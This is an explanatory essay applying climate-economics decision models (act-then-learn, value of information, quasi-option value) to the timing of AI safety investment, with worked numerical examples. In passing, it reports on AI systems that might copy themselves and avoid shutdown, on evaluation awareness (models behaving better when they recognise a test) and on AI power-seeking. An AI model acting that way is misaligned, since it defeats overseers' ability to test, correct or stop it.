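# Acting before or after learning: climate-policy decision models applied to AI risk

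## Two orders of deciding and learning

An act-then-learn model is a mathematical model of a decision made in stages. The decision-maker takes a first step before an important fact is known and can adjust later choices once it is. Climate economists built such models in the early 1990s to work out how far the world should cut greenhouse gas emissions before anyone knew how much harm those emissions would do. The same question arises for AI safety investment, which means spending on research, testing, institutions or protective measures to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Governments and companies must decide whether to spend this money while people still disagree about which dangerous capabilities (abilities that could cause or enable severe, large-scale harm) future systems will have.

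### The climate problem around 1990

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so warming depends on the stock built up over decades and very little on what any one year adds. The damage from waiting a few years to cut emissions is therefore not visible, but it is hard to reverse. *Three prongs for prudent climate policy* (Aldy and Zeckhauser, 2020) recounts that by 1990 an international advisory group was already recommending limits on warming of 1°C and 2°C. Proposals for fixed emission targets were also circulating in the United States and internationally.

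Nobody could say with much confidence what the targets would cost or how much good they would do. Thirty years later, the economist Robert Pindyck was still making both complaints in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (2020). He writes that cutting emissions by 5 or 10 percent is fairly easy, but halving them is likely to be quite costly, and no country has the experience to estimate the cost. As for the benefits, the "most likely" range for the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide ran from 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the economic harm from any given amount of warming was even more speculative.

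Research might narrow these uncertainties, which made waiting attractive. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, describes two ways countries could regret their choice. They could pay for strict cuts and then learn that the problem was mild, or do little and then learn that it was severe. The debate became a choice between risking one error and risking the other. Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, describe the debate at the time as one over whether to act now or later, and point out that any policy would need revising later anyway. Choosing a policy that governments can revise is a different decision from choosing one policy for a whole century.

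### Where the labels come from

Alan Manne of Stanford and Richard Richels of the Electric Power Research Institute included the possibility of revising decisions in their calculations. In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*, Manne and Richels (1992) used a computer model called Global 2100 to estimate what limits on carbon dioxide would cost in each region. They treated early cuts as something like an insurance premium and sought the cheapest combination of emission cuts, new technology and research into the scientific unknowns. The insurance idea had appeared earlier in an article of the same title (Manne and Richels, 1991).

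The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, credits the phrase "act then learn, then act again" to the 1992 book and to a 1999 paper by Valverde and colleagues. The best source for exact definitions is Manne's chapter in Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues' *Climate Change* (1996), a volume of workshop proceedings. The chapter reports on a comparison of seven climate-economy models within the Energy Modeling Forum, a Stanford exercise that runs different models on common assumptions. Manne needed names for two ways of running the models.

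Manne drew both orders as decision trees with two possible worlds, one favourable and one unfavourable. In the learn-then-act tree, the decision maker finds out at the start which world it is, then picks a policy for that world. In the act-then-learn tree, the decision maker first decides on investment in energy supply and conservation up to 2020, learns which world it is shortly after 2020, and then makes a new decision for that world.

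A learn-then-act run produces one best policy for each possible world, such as steadily rising emissions if warming does little harm and early limits on emissions if it does a lot. This is ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes an assumption and sees how the best policy changes. It helps identify which assumptions matter, but a government that does not know which world it is in cannot follow both policies. An act-then-learn run has to produce a single path up to 2020, because the government cannot tell the two worlds apart until then, and a separate path for each world afterwards. Webster notes that Manne and Richels present the two kinds of result side by side in the 1992 book and again in *The Greenhouse Debate* (1995).

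A modeller needs a probability for each world to compute the single path. Manne made clear that these probabilities are judgements, which his group based on surveys of expert opinion, not observed frequencies. Any probability that people assign to an AI danger with no precedent will also be a judgement.

### What the labels do not mean

The labels "act then learn" and "learn then act" describe when information arrives. They are not advice to act first or to wait for the facts. In an act-then-learn model, the "act" is whatever the decision maker does before the information arrives, including nothing. The best first step may be large, small or zero.

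Two act-then-learn calculations from climate policy support this. In the seven-model comparison, the best path before 2020 was close to the path for the favourable world, so it did not call for strong early action. In Webster's own climate model, the best first step was to set no emission limit.

Waiting is a policy of taking no costly measure until more is known. Someone who waits has made the first decision in an act-then-learn problem and will live with what happens before the answer arrives. A learn-then-act model has no such period, because the answer is available before anyone has to choose. So a person who says "let's learn first, then act" about a real danger is not describing a learn-then-act model, unless the danger and everything else stay the same during the learning.

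Manne anticipated the opposite misreading, that a small first step would be mistaken for an argument against doing anything. "Delay should not be confused with inaction," he wrote, and in the same passage he called for continued climate research, work on low-carbon energy and a modest carbon tax. In *Endogenous Risks and Learning in Climate Change Decision Analysis*, O'Neill, Ermoliev and Ermolieva still found climate debates framed as a choice between acting now and waiting to know more, and they cite the 1992 book as one of their examples. The IPCC's *Working Group III* put the question better: "what is the best course for the near-term given the long-term objective?"

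### The case in which nobody ever learns

A learn-then-act decision maker knows everything when making the first choice, while an act-then-learn decision maker knows nothing yet. Because of this difference, comparing the two orders does not show how the prospect of learning affects that choice. Isolating that effect requires a third case, in which the decision maker starts out as ignorant as in act-then-learn but never learns.

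Webster's model compares two cases, each with a decision today and another in ten years. In the "complete learning" case, all uncertainty about climate damage disappears before the second decision, while in the "no learning" case it remains unchanged. Any difference between the best first decisions in the two cases is the effect of expecting to learn.

Webster shows that the prospect of learning can call for doing less today, doing more, or changing nothing. He was arguing against the popular "wait to learn" argument, which assumes that if knowledge is coming, one should do less today. The prospect of learning makes no difference whenever today's choice leaves the marginal costs and marginal damages of tomorrow's choice unchanged, because nothing learned later would then give a reason to regret today's choice.

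The no-learning case is useful for comparison, but it may also be realistic. Pindyck thinks that some of the main climate uncertainties may not be resolved for decades, if ever, and observes that uncertainty about how temperature responds to carbon dioxide grew between the IPCC's 2007 and 2014 reports. Research sometimes shows that people knew less than they thought. Anyone who plans to wait for an answer before acting therefore needs some reason to expect one.

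### A worked example

A small example illustrates the three cases. Suppose a particular dangerous capability that no AI system has yet will arrive with probability p = 0.2. If it arrives and nobody has prepared, the loss is 100 in arbitrary units. A protective programme costs c = 8, and starting it now reduces that loss to 20. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of AI risk.

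The alternative is to wait and spend nothing unless evidence confirms the danger, in which case the programme starts at the same cost of 8. It may work less well because it starts late. R is the loss that remains despite a late programme.

| First step | Cost if the danger appears (20%) | Cost if it does not (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the programme now | 8 + 20 = 28 | 8 | 12 |
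| Wait; a late programme works just as well (R = 20) | 8 + 20 = 28 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Wait; a late programme works badly (R = 70) | 8 + 70 = 78 | 0 | 15.6 |
| Never prepare | 100 | 0 | 20 |

If starting late causes no loss, waiting costs less than half as much as starting now, because there is a four-in-five chance that the programme won't be needed. If a late programme leaves a loss of 70, starting now costs less. The two policies cost the same when that loss, R, is 52.

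If nobody will learn whether the danger is real until it strikes, preparing now has an expected cost of 12 and never preparing has one of 20, so it is right to start now. With the prospect of learning earlier, the best first step is to wait when R = 20 but still to prepare when R = 70, even though the coming evidence is equally good in both versions. In a learn-then-act model, the decision maker finds out today and incurs a cost of 28 with probability 0.2. The expected cost is 5.6, the same as for waiting when R = 20. Anyone who reasons about a real danger as if the facts will be known before the choice is due has therefore assumed, probably without noticing, that acting late adds no cost.

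The general rule takes two lines. Starting now costs c + 20p in expectation, and waiting costs p(c + R). Starting now is cheaper when

c + 20p < p(c + R), which simplifies to (1 − p)c < p(R − 20).

On the left is the expected waste, the money that a cautious decision maker spends on a danger that never shows up. On the right is the expected harm of being late. With p = 0.2 and c = 8 the expected waste is 6.4, and the expected harm of lateness reaches 6.4 when R − 20 is 32, hence the break-even at 52. (The formula applies as long as the late programme is worth buying at all. Above R = 92 it costs more than it saves, and the expected cost of waiting simply stays at 20.)

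Doubt about whether the danger is real enters this rule only through p. When p is 0.5, starting now is worthwhile if R exceeds 28. When p is 0.1, R must exceed 92, and below 0.1 this programme is not worth starting now however badly a late one would do. At 0.2, the decision maker should wait if R is 20 but start now if R is 70, so "we don't know enough yet" doesn't justify waiting without a claim about R.

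R depends mostly on lead time, the time between starting a protective measure and having it work. Suppose the loss of 100 falls evenly over the ten years after the capability arrives, 10 a year, and a working programme cuts this to 2 a year. If confirmation comes only when the capability does, and the programme then takes L years to work, the total loss is 10L + 2(10 − L), or 20 + 8L. This reaches the break-even value of 52 when L is four, so waiting for confirmation is better only if the programme takes less than four years to work. Each year of advance warning adds a year to the break-even lead time, so evidence that comes two years before the capability raises it to six years.

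The climate literature calls the same idea inertia. The IPCC treats the interplay of inertia and uncertainty as the core of the issue, since without inertia a government could correct any course at no cost. It quotes the energy economist Michael Grubb, who warns that a world that spends two decades aiming for a carbon dioxide concentration of 500 parts per million may find it is too late for 400, however urgent the lower figure has become. Manne compared the problem to driving on a foggy road, where a driver's speed should depend on how far ahead he can see and how quickly he can change course. In the example, the distance he can see corresponds to the warning time, and the time he needs to brake corresponds to the lead time.

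The example assumes that the later evidence is conclusive and that the programme still costs 8 in a rush, though any extra cost of hurrying can be included in R. It also counts only expected costs, so it treats a one-in-five chance of losing 100 as no worse than losing 20 for certain. Pindyck argues that society is far from risk-neutral, which gives early action additional insurance value. Risk aversion lowers the break-even value of R below 52, because starting now limits the worst-case loss to 28, while waiting leaves it at 8 + R. But the break-even stays above 20. When R is 20, waiting has the same worst case as starting now and saves the 8 if the danger doesn't appear, so even a very risk-averse decision maker should wait.

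### Several things that "acting" can mean

So far the programme has been a single measure that somebody either adopts or does not, but real policies combine several measures. Manne wrote that immediate emission cuts were "only one among several competing possibilities", and Aldy and Zeckhauser distinguish between cutting emissions, adapting to a warmer climate and reflecting sunlight back into space, which have very different costs. Actions on AI risk vary at least as much. They include funding research, building the capacity to test AI systems, imposing binding rules on developers, and slowing development down.

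The rule applies to each of these separately. Divide both sides by p and it reads: start now if being early reduces the loss by more than c(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.2 that is four times the cost of the measure. Suppose that a research programme costs 1 and that starting it late would add 10 to the loss, while a general slowdown costs 12 and ordering it late would add 30. The thresholds are 4 and 48. The research should start now and the slowdown should wait, and the person who recommends both is using one probability and one rule throughout. (Again the figures are only there to show the mechanics.)

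Research is the easiest of the four to stop. A funder can decline to renew a grant, and some of the findings may be useful even if the danger never appears. If half of the 8 in the worked example were recovered through such findings, the break-even would fall from R = 52 to R = 36. Research is also slow, because people need training and some experiments take years. Spending a great deal of money in the year of the emergency will not make up all of the lost time.

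Testing capacity means the staff, computing power and procedures for finding out what a system can do. Unlike the other items on the list, it prevents nothing by itself, but it can bring confirmation forward. In the ten-year version of the example, each extra year of warning reduces R by 8, up to the point where the programme is ready on time, and so reduces the expected cost of waiting by 1.6. Building tests early therefore makes it more reasonable to delay other measures, so wanting testing now and binding rules later is a coherent position rather than a compromise between two camps.

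Companies that have to comply with binding rules bear a large part of the cost. If a legislature repeals a rule, the companies do not get back what they spent on meeting it, and a rule that legislators write before they know what form the danger will take may target the wrong thing. But drafting a law and staffing a regulator take time, so the lead time can be long too. A government can also begin with a hedge, a limited first step short of full action.

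The main drawback of slowing development is that the benefits of AI arrive later, including in the four cases out of five where the danger never comes. A government can lift a slowdown at any time but cannot recover the lost time. At p = 0.2, a measure that leaves a loss of 20 is not worthwhile if it costs more than 16, even when the only alternative is never to prepare, so an expensive slowdown is hard to justify in this example unless the probability is higher. It is easier to justify if it gives slower protective work time to finish. Being able to slow development on short notice costs much less than slowing it today, but this also has a lead time, because somebody has to work out beforehand who can give the order and how to check that developers are obeying it.

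## What evidence about AI capabilities is worth, and when it arrives

The worked example assumed that the later evidence would be conclusive, but real tests of AI systems miss things, and some results come too late to use. The standard measure of such evidence is the value of information, meaning how much the expected outcome improves when someone decides with the evidence rather than without it. Unlike perfect information, which settles the question, imperfect information only shifts the probabilities. Even a large shift has no value if it wouldn't change the decision.

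### Pricing a test

The calculation is simplest if the programme must either start today or never start. As before, the danger has a probability of 0.2, the programme costs 8, and the loss is 20 with the programme and 100 without it.

With no evidence, the decision maker prepares, at an expected cost of 12. If they could find out today, for certain, whether the capability will arrive, they would be in the learn-then-act case, which costs 28 if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, or 5.6 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 12 − 5.6 = 6.4. Since the decision maker was going to prepare anyway, the information helps only if it shows that the capability will not arrive, which saves the 8 they would have spent preparing. This has a probability of 0.8, so the expected saving is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

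Next, suppose a test never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the dangerous cases. A positive result has probability 0.1 and proves the danger. A negative result has probability 0.9, which is 0.8 for cases with no danger plus 0.1 for dangerous cases the test misses. The probability of danger after a negative result is therefore 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percent. Preparing then has an expected cost of 8 + 0.11 × 20, or about 10.2, compared with 11.1 for not preparing, so the decision maker prepares after either result. This makes the test worth nothing, even though a negative result nearly halves the probability of danger.

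A test that catches 80 percent of dangers does better. A negative result now has probability 0.84, including 0.04 for missed danger, so it lowers the probability of danger to 4.8 percent. The expected loss is then 4.8 without preparation and about 9 with it, so the decision maker can drop the programme. Following the test gives an expected loss of 0.16 × 28 = 4.48 from the dangers it catches and 0.04 × 100 = 4 from those it misses, for a total of 8.48. The expected loss without the test is 12, so the test is worth 12 − 8.48 = 3.52.

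In general, if the test catches a share s of the dangerous cases, following it costs 20 − 14.4s, and its value is

14.4s − 8, or zero where that is negative.

The test's value stays at zero until s passes 5/9, about 56 percent. Below that, a negative result leaves the probability of danger above 10 percent, the level at which preparing and not preparing cost the same. If the test also raises false alarms in a share f of the harmless cases, its value drops by 6.4f, less than half the drop from missing the same share of dangerous cases.

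The value also depends on what the decision maker believed beforehand. Here are the same tests, still without false alarms, for decision makers with different starting probabilities.

| Probability of danger before the test | Best choice without a test | Test catching half | Test catching 80% | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do not prepare | 1.8 | 2.88 | 3.6 |
| 10% | Either | 3.6 | 5.76 | 7.2 |
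| 20% | Prepare | 0 | 3.52 | 6.4 |
| 50% | Prepare | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Evidence is worth most to someone who is undecided, so two people who estimate the probability differently can reasonably disagree about whether a test is worth running. The test that catches half of true cases is useless to someone who puts the probability at 20 percent, because a negative result would be too weak to make them cancel the programme. Someone who puts it at 5 percent should pay up to 1.8 for the test, because a positive result would lead them to start a programme.

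So a test is worth running only if it can change the decision, costs less than it saves, and arrives while the decision still has its effect. Suppose the perfect answer comes later, and a programme that starts then leaves a loss of R, as in the earlier example. The answer is then worth 10.4 − 0.2R. That is 6.4 when R is 20, where a late programme works as well as an early one, 3.2 when R is 36, and nothing once R reaches 52.

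All of these values are specific to this programme. If it cost 1 instead of 8 and worked equally well, perfect information about the danger would be worth only 0.8, so it would hardly matter whether better evidence was coming.

### How fast climate economists expected to learn

In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?* (1997), Nordhaus and Popp used a climate-economy model with probabilities attached to its uncertain inputs, and valued better knowledge by five different methods. They estimated that resolving the uncertainty sooner was worth between $1 billion and $2 billion for each year gained. Knowing how much damage warming does and how much it costs to cut emissions accounted for 75 percent of the value. The rest came from all the other uncertainties, including those in the physical science of the climate.

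That calculation estimates the value of an earlier answer. Other economists tried to estimate when the answer would come. They used Bayesian learning, in which a planner starts with a probability for each possible value of an unknown (the prior) and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as observations come in. Kelly and Kolstad (1999) did this for the heat capacity of the ocean. Random weather hides the effect of greenhouse gases in the temperature record, so the planner learns little from each year's reading. Learning took about 90 years, according to Kelly and Tan's *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (2013). It can take even longer when, as in *The Climate Change Learning Curve*, the planner is uncertain about both the effect of carbon on temperature and the tendency of one warm year to follow another. Either could then explain a run of hot years, and telling them apart may take thousands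 of years.

Kelly and Tan asked whether a planner needs to know the exact value of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows from a doubling of greenhouse gases. Their prior has a mean of 2.76°C and a fat upper tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off slowly. They count everything from 4.26°C upwards as the tail. The planner needs 50 to 100 years to estimate climate sensitivity to within 5 percent, but only about 17 years on average to rule out the tail with 99.9 percent confidence, because every reading that fits a moderate value is also evidence against an extreme one. In the published version (Kelly and Tan, 2015), they call this "tail learning".

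This matters a good deal for policy because the tail supplies nearly all of the reason for extra caution. If the planner will never learn, the best current emissions are 38 percent lower than if the climate sensitivity were certain. The prospect of fairly fast learning halves that extra early cut, to 19 percent.

Kelly and Tan find that learning is slower if the true climate sensitivity is high, because the observations must first raise the estimate from a moderate starting value and then distinguish a bad case from a very bad one. The 17-year average is short partly because the prior gives those bad cases little weight. Even so, with a true value of 5°C, the planner's emissions in their model come within 1 percent of the fully informed level after 14 years, but stay slightly below it for 53 years to make up for the early excess.

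In practice, learning about climate sensitivity has taken longer than 17 years. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes it as "stubbornly uncertain" about 45 years after the Charney Report, an early scientific assessment of it. The preprint gives two reasons why learning could speed up. The effect of carbon dioxide is growing relative to the cooling effect of aerosols (fine particles in the air), and warming is growing relative to natural variation. Both trends make the evidence clearer as the problem grows.

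### Learning the wrong thing

The planners in these models may learn slowly, but the possibilities they consider always include the truth, which isn't guaranteed for real experts. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) use the term "negative learning" for cases in which new technical information moves scientific beliefs away from what later turns out to be the right answer.

One of their cases is the ozone layer. In the early 1980s chemists revised their models, and the projected damage from chlorofluorocarbons shrank. By 1984 the expected long-run loss of total ozone was only 2 to 4 percent if emissions stayed at their 1980 level, and nobody had yet observed any loss of total ozone. Many governments chose to wait and learn. Then scientists discovered severe depletion over Antarctica. The models had generally left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles, which turned out to matter.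 Researchers had meanwhile reduced the uncertainty about the gas reactions that the models did include, so the experts had good reason to feel they knew more.

The same three authors simulated the problem in DICE, a widely used climate-economy model. They added a hidden feedback that amplifies warming once temperatures have risen by about one degree, and gave the planner a model without it. The planner updates by the correct Bayesian rule each decade from 2000 to 2040. In most runs, the planner becomes confident in a climate sensitivity that is too high but still underpredicts later warming, because the missing feedback works differently from the one the planner is adjusting. Forecasts for a century ahead get worse as data accumulates. If the planner learns the truth only in 2100, the expected loss is $1.1 trillion in present value. With a hidden feedback that dampens warming, the planner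 overspends on emission cuts, and the expected loss is about $10 billion. The two feedbacks differ in strength, so the comparison is rough. Because the planner's model was flawed by design, the simulation shows that negative learning can be expensive, but not how common it is.

The textbook result that information never has negative value, because the decision maker can always ignore it, holds only if the decision maker knows how good the evidence is. Suppose everyone believes that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous cases when it catches 30 percent. They follow it, cancel the programme after a negative result, and incur an expected cost of 20 − 14.4 × 0.3 = 15.68. Without the test they would have prepared at a cost of 12, so the test makes them worse off by 3.68.

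### What would change minds about AI

People who plan to wait for better evidence about AI assume that it will bring people closer to agreement, or at least move somebody across a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, looked for evidence that might do this. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in spring 2023 between 11 people worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

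At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 percent. The sceptics then worked for a median of 80 hours and the worried group for a median of 31, after which their median estimates were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

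The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Answering a top crux was expected to close the gap by about 5 percent, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

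The five percent figure is an average over the possible answers. Such averages stay small because people's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.12 percent who would move to 12 percent after seeing some demonstration can give that demonstration at most a 1 percent chance of happening, even though it would raise the sceptic's probability a hundredfold. The low figure is therefore compatible with a dramatic convergence that neither side expects.

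The institute ran a second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), to find better questions. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their view on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But the best interview question scored only 6.34 percent of the possible maximum, and the best popular question scored 0.28 percent. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from eight people's quick judgements about tiny probabilities.

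The two most informative questions concern events that are themselves severe harms, which is more worrying than their scores. The first is whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffective response. The second is whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year. If it takes such events to persuade sceptics, the most persuasive evidence will come after some of the damage that early action was supposed to prevent.

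The two groups also want different evidence. The most informative questions for the worried experts tended to concern alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or harmful attempts by AI systems to gain power. Evidence about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities would do little to change either group's views.

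McCaslin and colleagues call their metric "value of information", but it measures how much a belief is likely to change, whether or not any decision changes with it. Whether the disagreement about the danger matters depends on the policy being considered. A policy is worth adopting when the probability of danger exceeds the policy's cost divided by the loss it prevents. Someone at 0.12 percent and someone at 20 percent should therefore both adopt a policy that prevents a loss more than about 830 times its cost, and both reject one that prevents a loss less than five times its cost. Evidence about the danger has decision value only for policies between these thresholds. The range is wide, and expensive policies such as a general slowdown could easily fall inside it.

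### What the tests can measure

From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test directly whether AI helped them do biology laboratory work. This is about as close as anyone can safely get to measuring whether AI would help a novice make a biological weapon. The main result was null, which is useful evidence about the models of mid-2025. But the report came out in February 2026, about half a year after the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. Finding out whether the current models help novices would take another trial, with another delay.

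Tests of software skills are much faster, but they can't reliably measure the most capable systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the system completes half the time. By May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the tests can show that such a system is very capable but not how capable it is.

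This is a problem for plans that rely on triggers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend deciding in advance which observations should prompt a change of plan. Language models mostly drafted this RAND report, and human researchers checked it. One example is AI systems that can complete several-week software projects without help. Even two working weeks come to about 80 hours, five times the length at which METR's figures stop being reliable. METR or someone else can write longer tasks, but anyone who adopts such a trigger needs those tasks to exist before systems reach it.

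The RAND report also says that leading benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, often saturate within two years, meaning that scores get too close to the top to distinguish between systems. Training data may also contain the test questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memory and overstates what the system can do.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test err in the other direction, because the model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose during an OpenAI training run. Such a rise makes it harder to know what share of dangerous cases the tests miss, but it doesn't measure that share, since a model may recognise a test without behaving differently. In the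 worked example, if a test that used to catch 80 percent of dangerous cases now catches 50 percent, and its users still assume 80, following it costs 12.8, slightly more than preparing without a test.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have not settled either. The RAND report cites a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. The report also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. In the report's judgement, the uncertainty "may not resolve before consequential decisions must be made".

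### What the sceptic gets right

Even so, AI evaluators have big advantages over climate scientists. The planner in Kelly and Tan's model has to wait for new weather observations. An evaluator can test each new model when it comes out, repeat the test cheaply and change one condition at a time. There are also remedies for the known faults in the tests, such as the benchmarks with new questions every month and the secret test sets that the RAND report describes. We therefore can't use the ninety years of learning about the ocean to estimate how long it takes to find out whether a model can break into a computer.

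Null results are also evidence, because if a positive result would make someone more worried, a negative one has to make that person less worried, at least a little. The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study accepted that they would be less concerned if no evaluator had found the dangerous capabilities by 2030, since years of progress would have passed without those capabilities appearing.

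Weak tests can also be useful in combination. In the worked example, a test that catches half of the dangerous cases is worth nothing by itself, but two such tests together catch 75 percent if their misses are independent. Two negative results then lower the probability of danger from 20 percent to about 6 percent, below the 10 percent threshold, and the pair is worth 14.4 × 0.75 − 8 = 2.8. A sceptic who points to a series of reassuring results may therefore have a good argument even if no single result is convincing. The argument fails if the tests miss the same cases. If a model recognises both tests, or both evaluators overlook the same way of getting the best performance out of it, the second result adds almost nothing to the first. Tests on last year's models also provide weaker evidence about next year's.

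The sceptic is also right that a capability score does not measure harm. An ability does damage only if somebody uses it and the defences fail. The RAND report accounts for this by recommending that evaluators ask whether a new capability changes an existing risk, for example by giving attackers in cybersecurity an advantage over defenders. In Nordhaus and Popp's model, most of the value lay in knowing the damage and the cost of preventing it, neither of which a capability test measures. Their result suggests that questions like RAND's deserve much of the research money.

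If a high capability score does not establish the danger, measuring scores often and cheaply does not resolve the uncertainty about it either. Anyone who considers these scores a poor guide to harm but wants to wait for more of them needs to explain which evidence would settle the matter. Some of that evidence may come only through wider use of the technology.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to harm that has already started.

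The quality of the evidence affects whether acting early or waiting is worse. In the earlier version of the worked example, where a late programme is possible, waiting for conclusive evidence is better than starting now as long as R, the loss that remains after a late programme, is below 52. If the evidence identifies only 80 percent of dangerous cases, the expected cost of starting the programme only after a positive result is 0.16(8 + R) + 4, and R has to be below 42 for waiting to be better. If it identifies only half, waiting for a positive result has a higher expected cost than starting now, even when a late programme works as well as an early one.

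## Irreversible harm and irreversible spending

Better evidence only helps people who can still change course when it arrives. The worked example has two permanent losses, the 8 spent on a programme that turns out to be unnecessary and the harm that a late programme fails to prevent. Economists first studied such irreversibility in decisions about land, where only one of the choices is permanent.

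### Developing a wild valley

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate 1974 paper by the economist Claude Henry studied irreversible development when its future consequences are uncertain. *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version. A planner can permanently develop a tract of land now, or wait and decide whether to develop it after learning how much each use of the land is worth.

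Write B₁(1) for the first-period benefit of developing and B₁(0) for that of preserving. The second-period benefits, B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ), depend on an unknown θ. E stands for the expected value. Developing now is worth

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Preserving now is worth one amount to a planner who will learn θ and another to a planner who won't:

V_learn(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

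V_no learning(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The first planner picks the better use for each value of θ, while the second has to pick one use for all of them. The quasi-option value, V_learn(0) − V_no learning(0), is the extra value of avoiding an irreversible step now because information will arrive before the next decision. It can't be negative, because the first planner could always ignore θ.

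Learning adds nothing to V(1), because a planner who has developed the land has no choice left to make. The prospect of learning can therefore only favour preservation, a result called the irreversibility effect.

Suppose mining a valley would earn 1 in the first period and 6 in the second. Left untouched, the valley is worth nothing in the first period and either 10 or 0 in the second, with equal probability. Mining now is therefore worth 7. If the planner waits but never learns the valley's value, its expected value is 5, so the planner will mine in the second period and earn 6. This planner should mine now. A planner who will learn the value before the second period can keep the valley if it is worth 10 and mine it otherwise. Waiting is then worth 8 on average, so this planner should wait. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, 8 − 6 = 2.

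The planner cares only about the average amount of money, so the positive quasi-option value doesn't come from risk aversion. If the planner is risk-averse, the benefits can be measured in utility, which may change the size of the quasi-option value but can't make it negative. The effect requires the development to be permanent. If the planner could restore the valley at no cost, mining now would be worth 1 + 8 = 9, and there would be no reason to wait. The OECD likewise says the concept requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

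*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that a planner should act now only if the project's ordinary net present value exceeds the sum of its quasi-option value and what Traeger calls its simple option value. The simple option value is the gain from postponing the mine instead of giving it up, even without new information, which here is 6 − 5 = 1. Mining now beats preserving the valley forever by 7 − 5 = 2. This equals the quasi-option value alone but is less than the sum of 3, so waiting is better.

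Traeger shows that quasi-option value differs from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined for business investments, although Fisher had argued that the two are equivalent. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the value of the best plan when the project can be postponed, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. In the valley example, that is 8 − 7 = 1, half the quasi-option value.

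### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

The choice about the valley is clear because preserving it can always be reversed. Climate policy has no fully reversible option. Carbon dioxide's long life favours cutting emissions early, but the money spent on cutting them is mostly sunk, which favours delay. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes Kolstad's 1996 point that a country that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low "cannot instantly reduce the abatement capital stock".

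In the rule from the worked example, (1 − p)c < p(R − 20), the left side is sunk spending and the right side is irreversible harm. If the money were fully refunded whenever the danger failed to appear, the left side would be zero, and starting now would be right whenever a late programme did any worse than an early one.

Pindyck illustrates the conflict with a country that decides today and again in 40 years. Each time, it can spend nothing and emit 10 units of carbon dioxide, or spend 6 percent of GDP and emit 2. Before the second decision, it learns whether the gas is harmful, which has a probability of one half. If it is, the country loses a share of GDP equal to 1 − 1/(1 + 0.03M), where M is the amount then in the air, and cutting emissions in the second period is worth the cost whatever the country did in the first.

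If half of the early emissions disappear within the 40 years, M is 7 without an early cut and 3 with one. The losses are 17.4 and 8.3 percent of GDP, so the early cut saves about 9.1 points if the gas is harmful, or 4.5 on average. The average saving is less than the cut's cost of 6, so the country should wait. If none of the early emissions disappear, M is 12 without the cut and 4 with it, the average saving is 7.9 points, and the country should cut now. (Pindyck reports 7.5 because he rounds along the way.) If the cut cost 8 percent instead, the two choices would be about equally good.

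These examples show that permanence makes early cuts more valuable. They don't show how the prospect of learning affects the decision, because Pindyck doesn't compare them with the case of a country that never learns. In the version where half of the gas disappears, a country that never learns would also make the second cut, and the early cut would still save 4.5 points on average. So the country in Pindyck's example waits because the early cut is too expensive, not because it expects to learn more.

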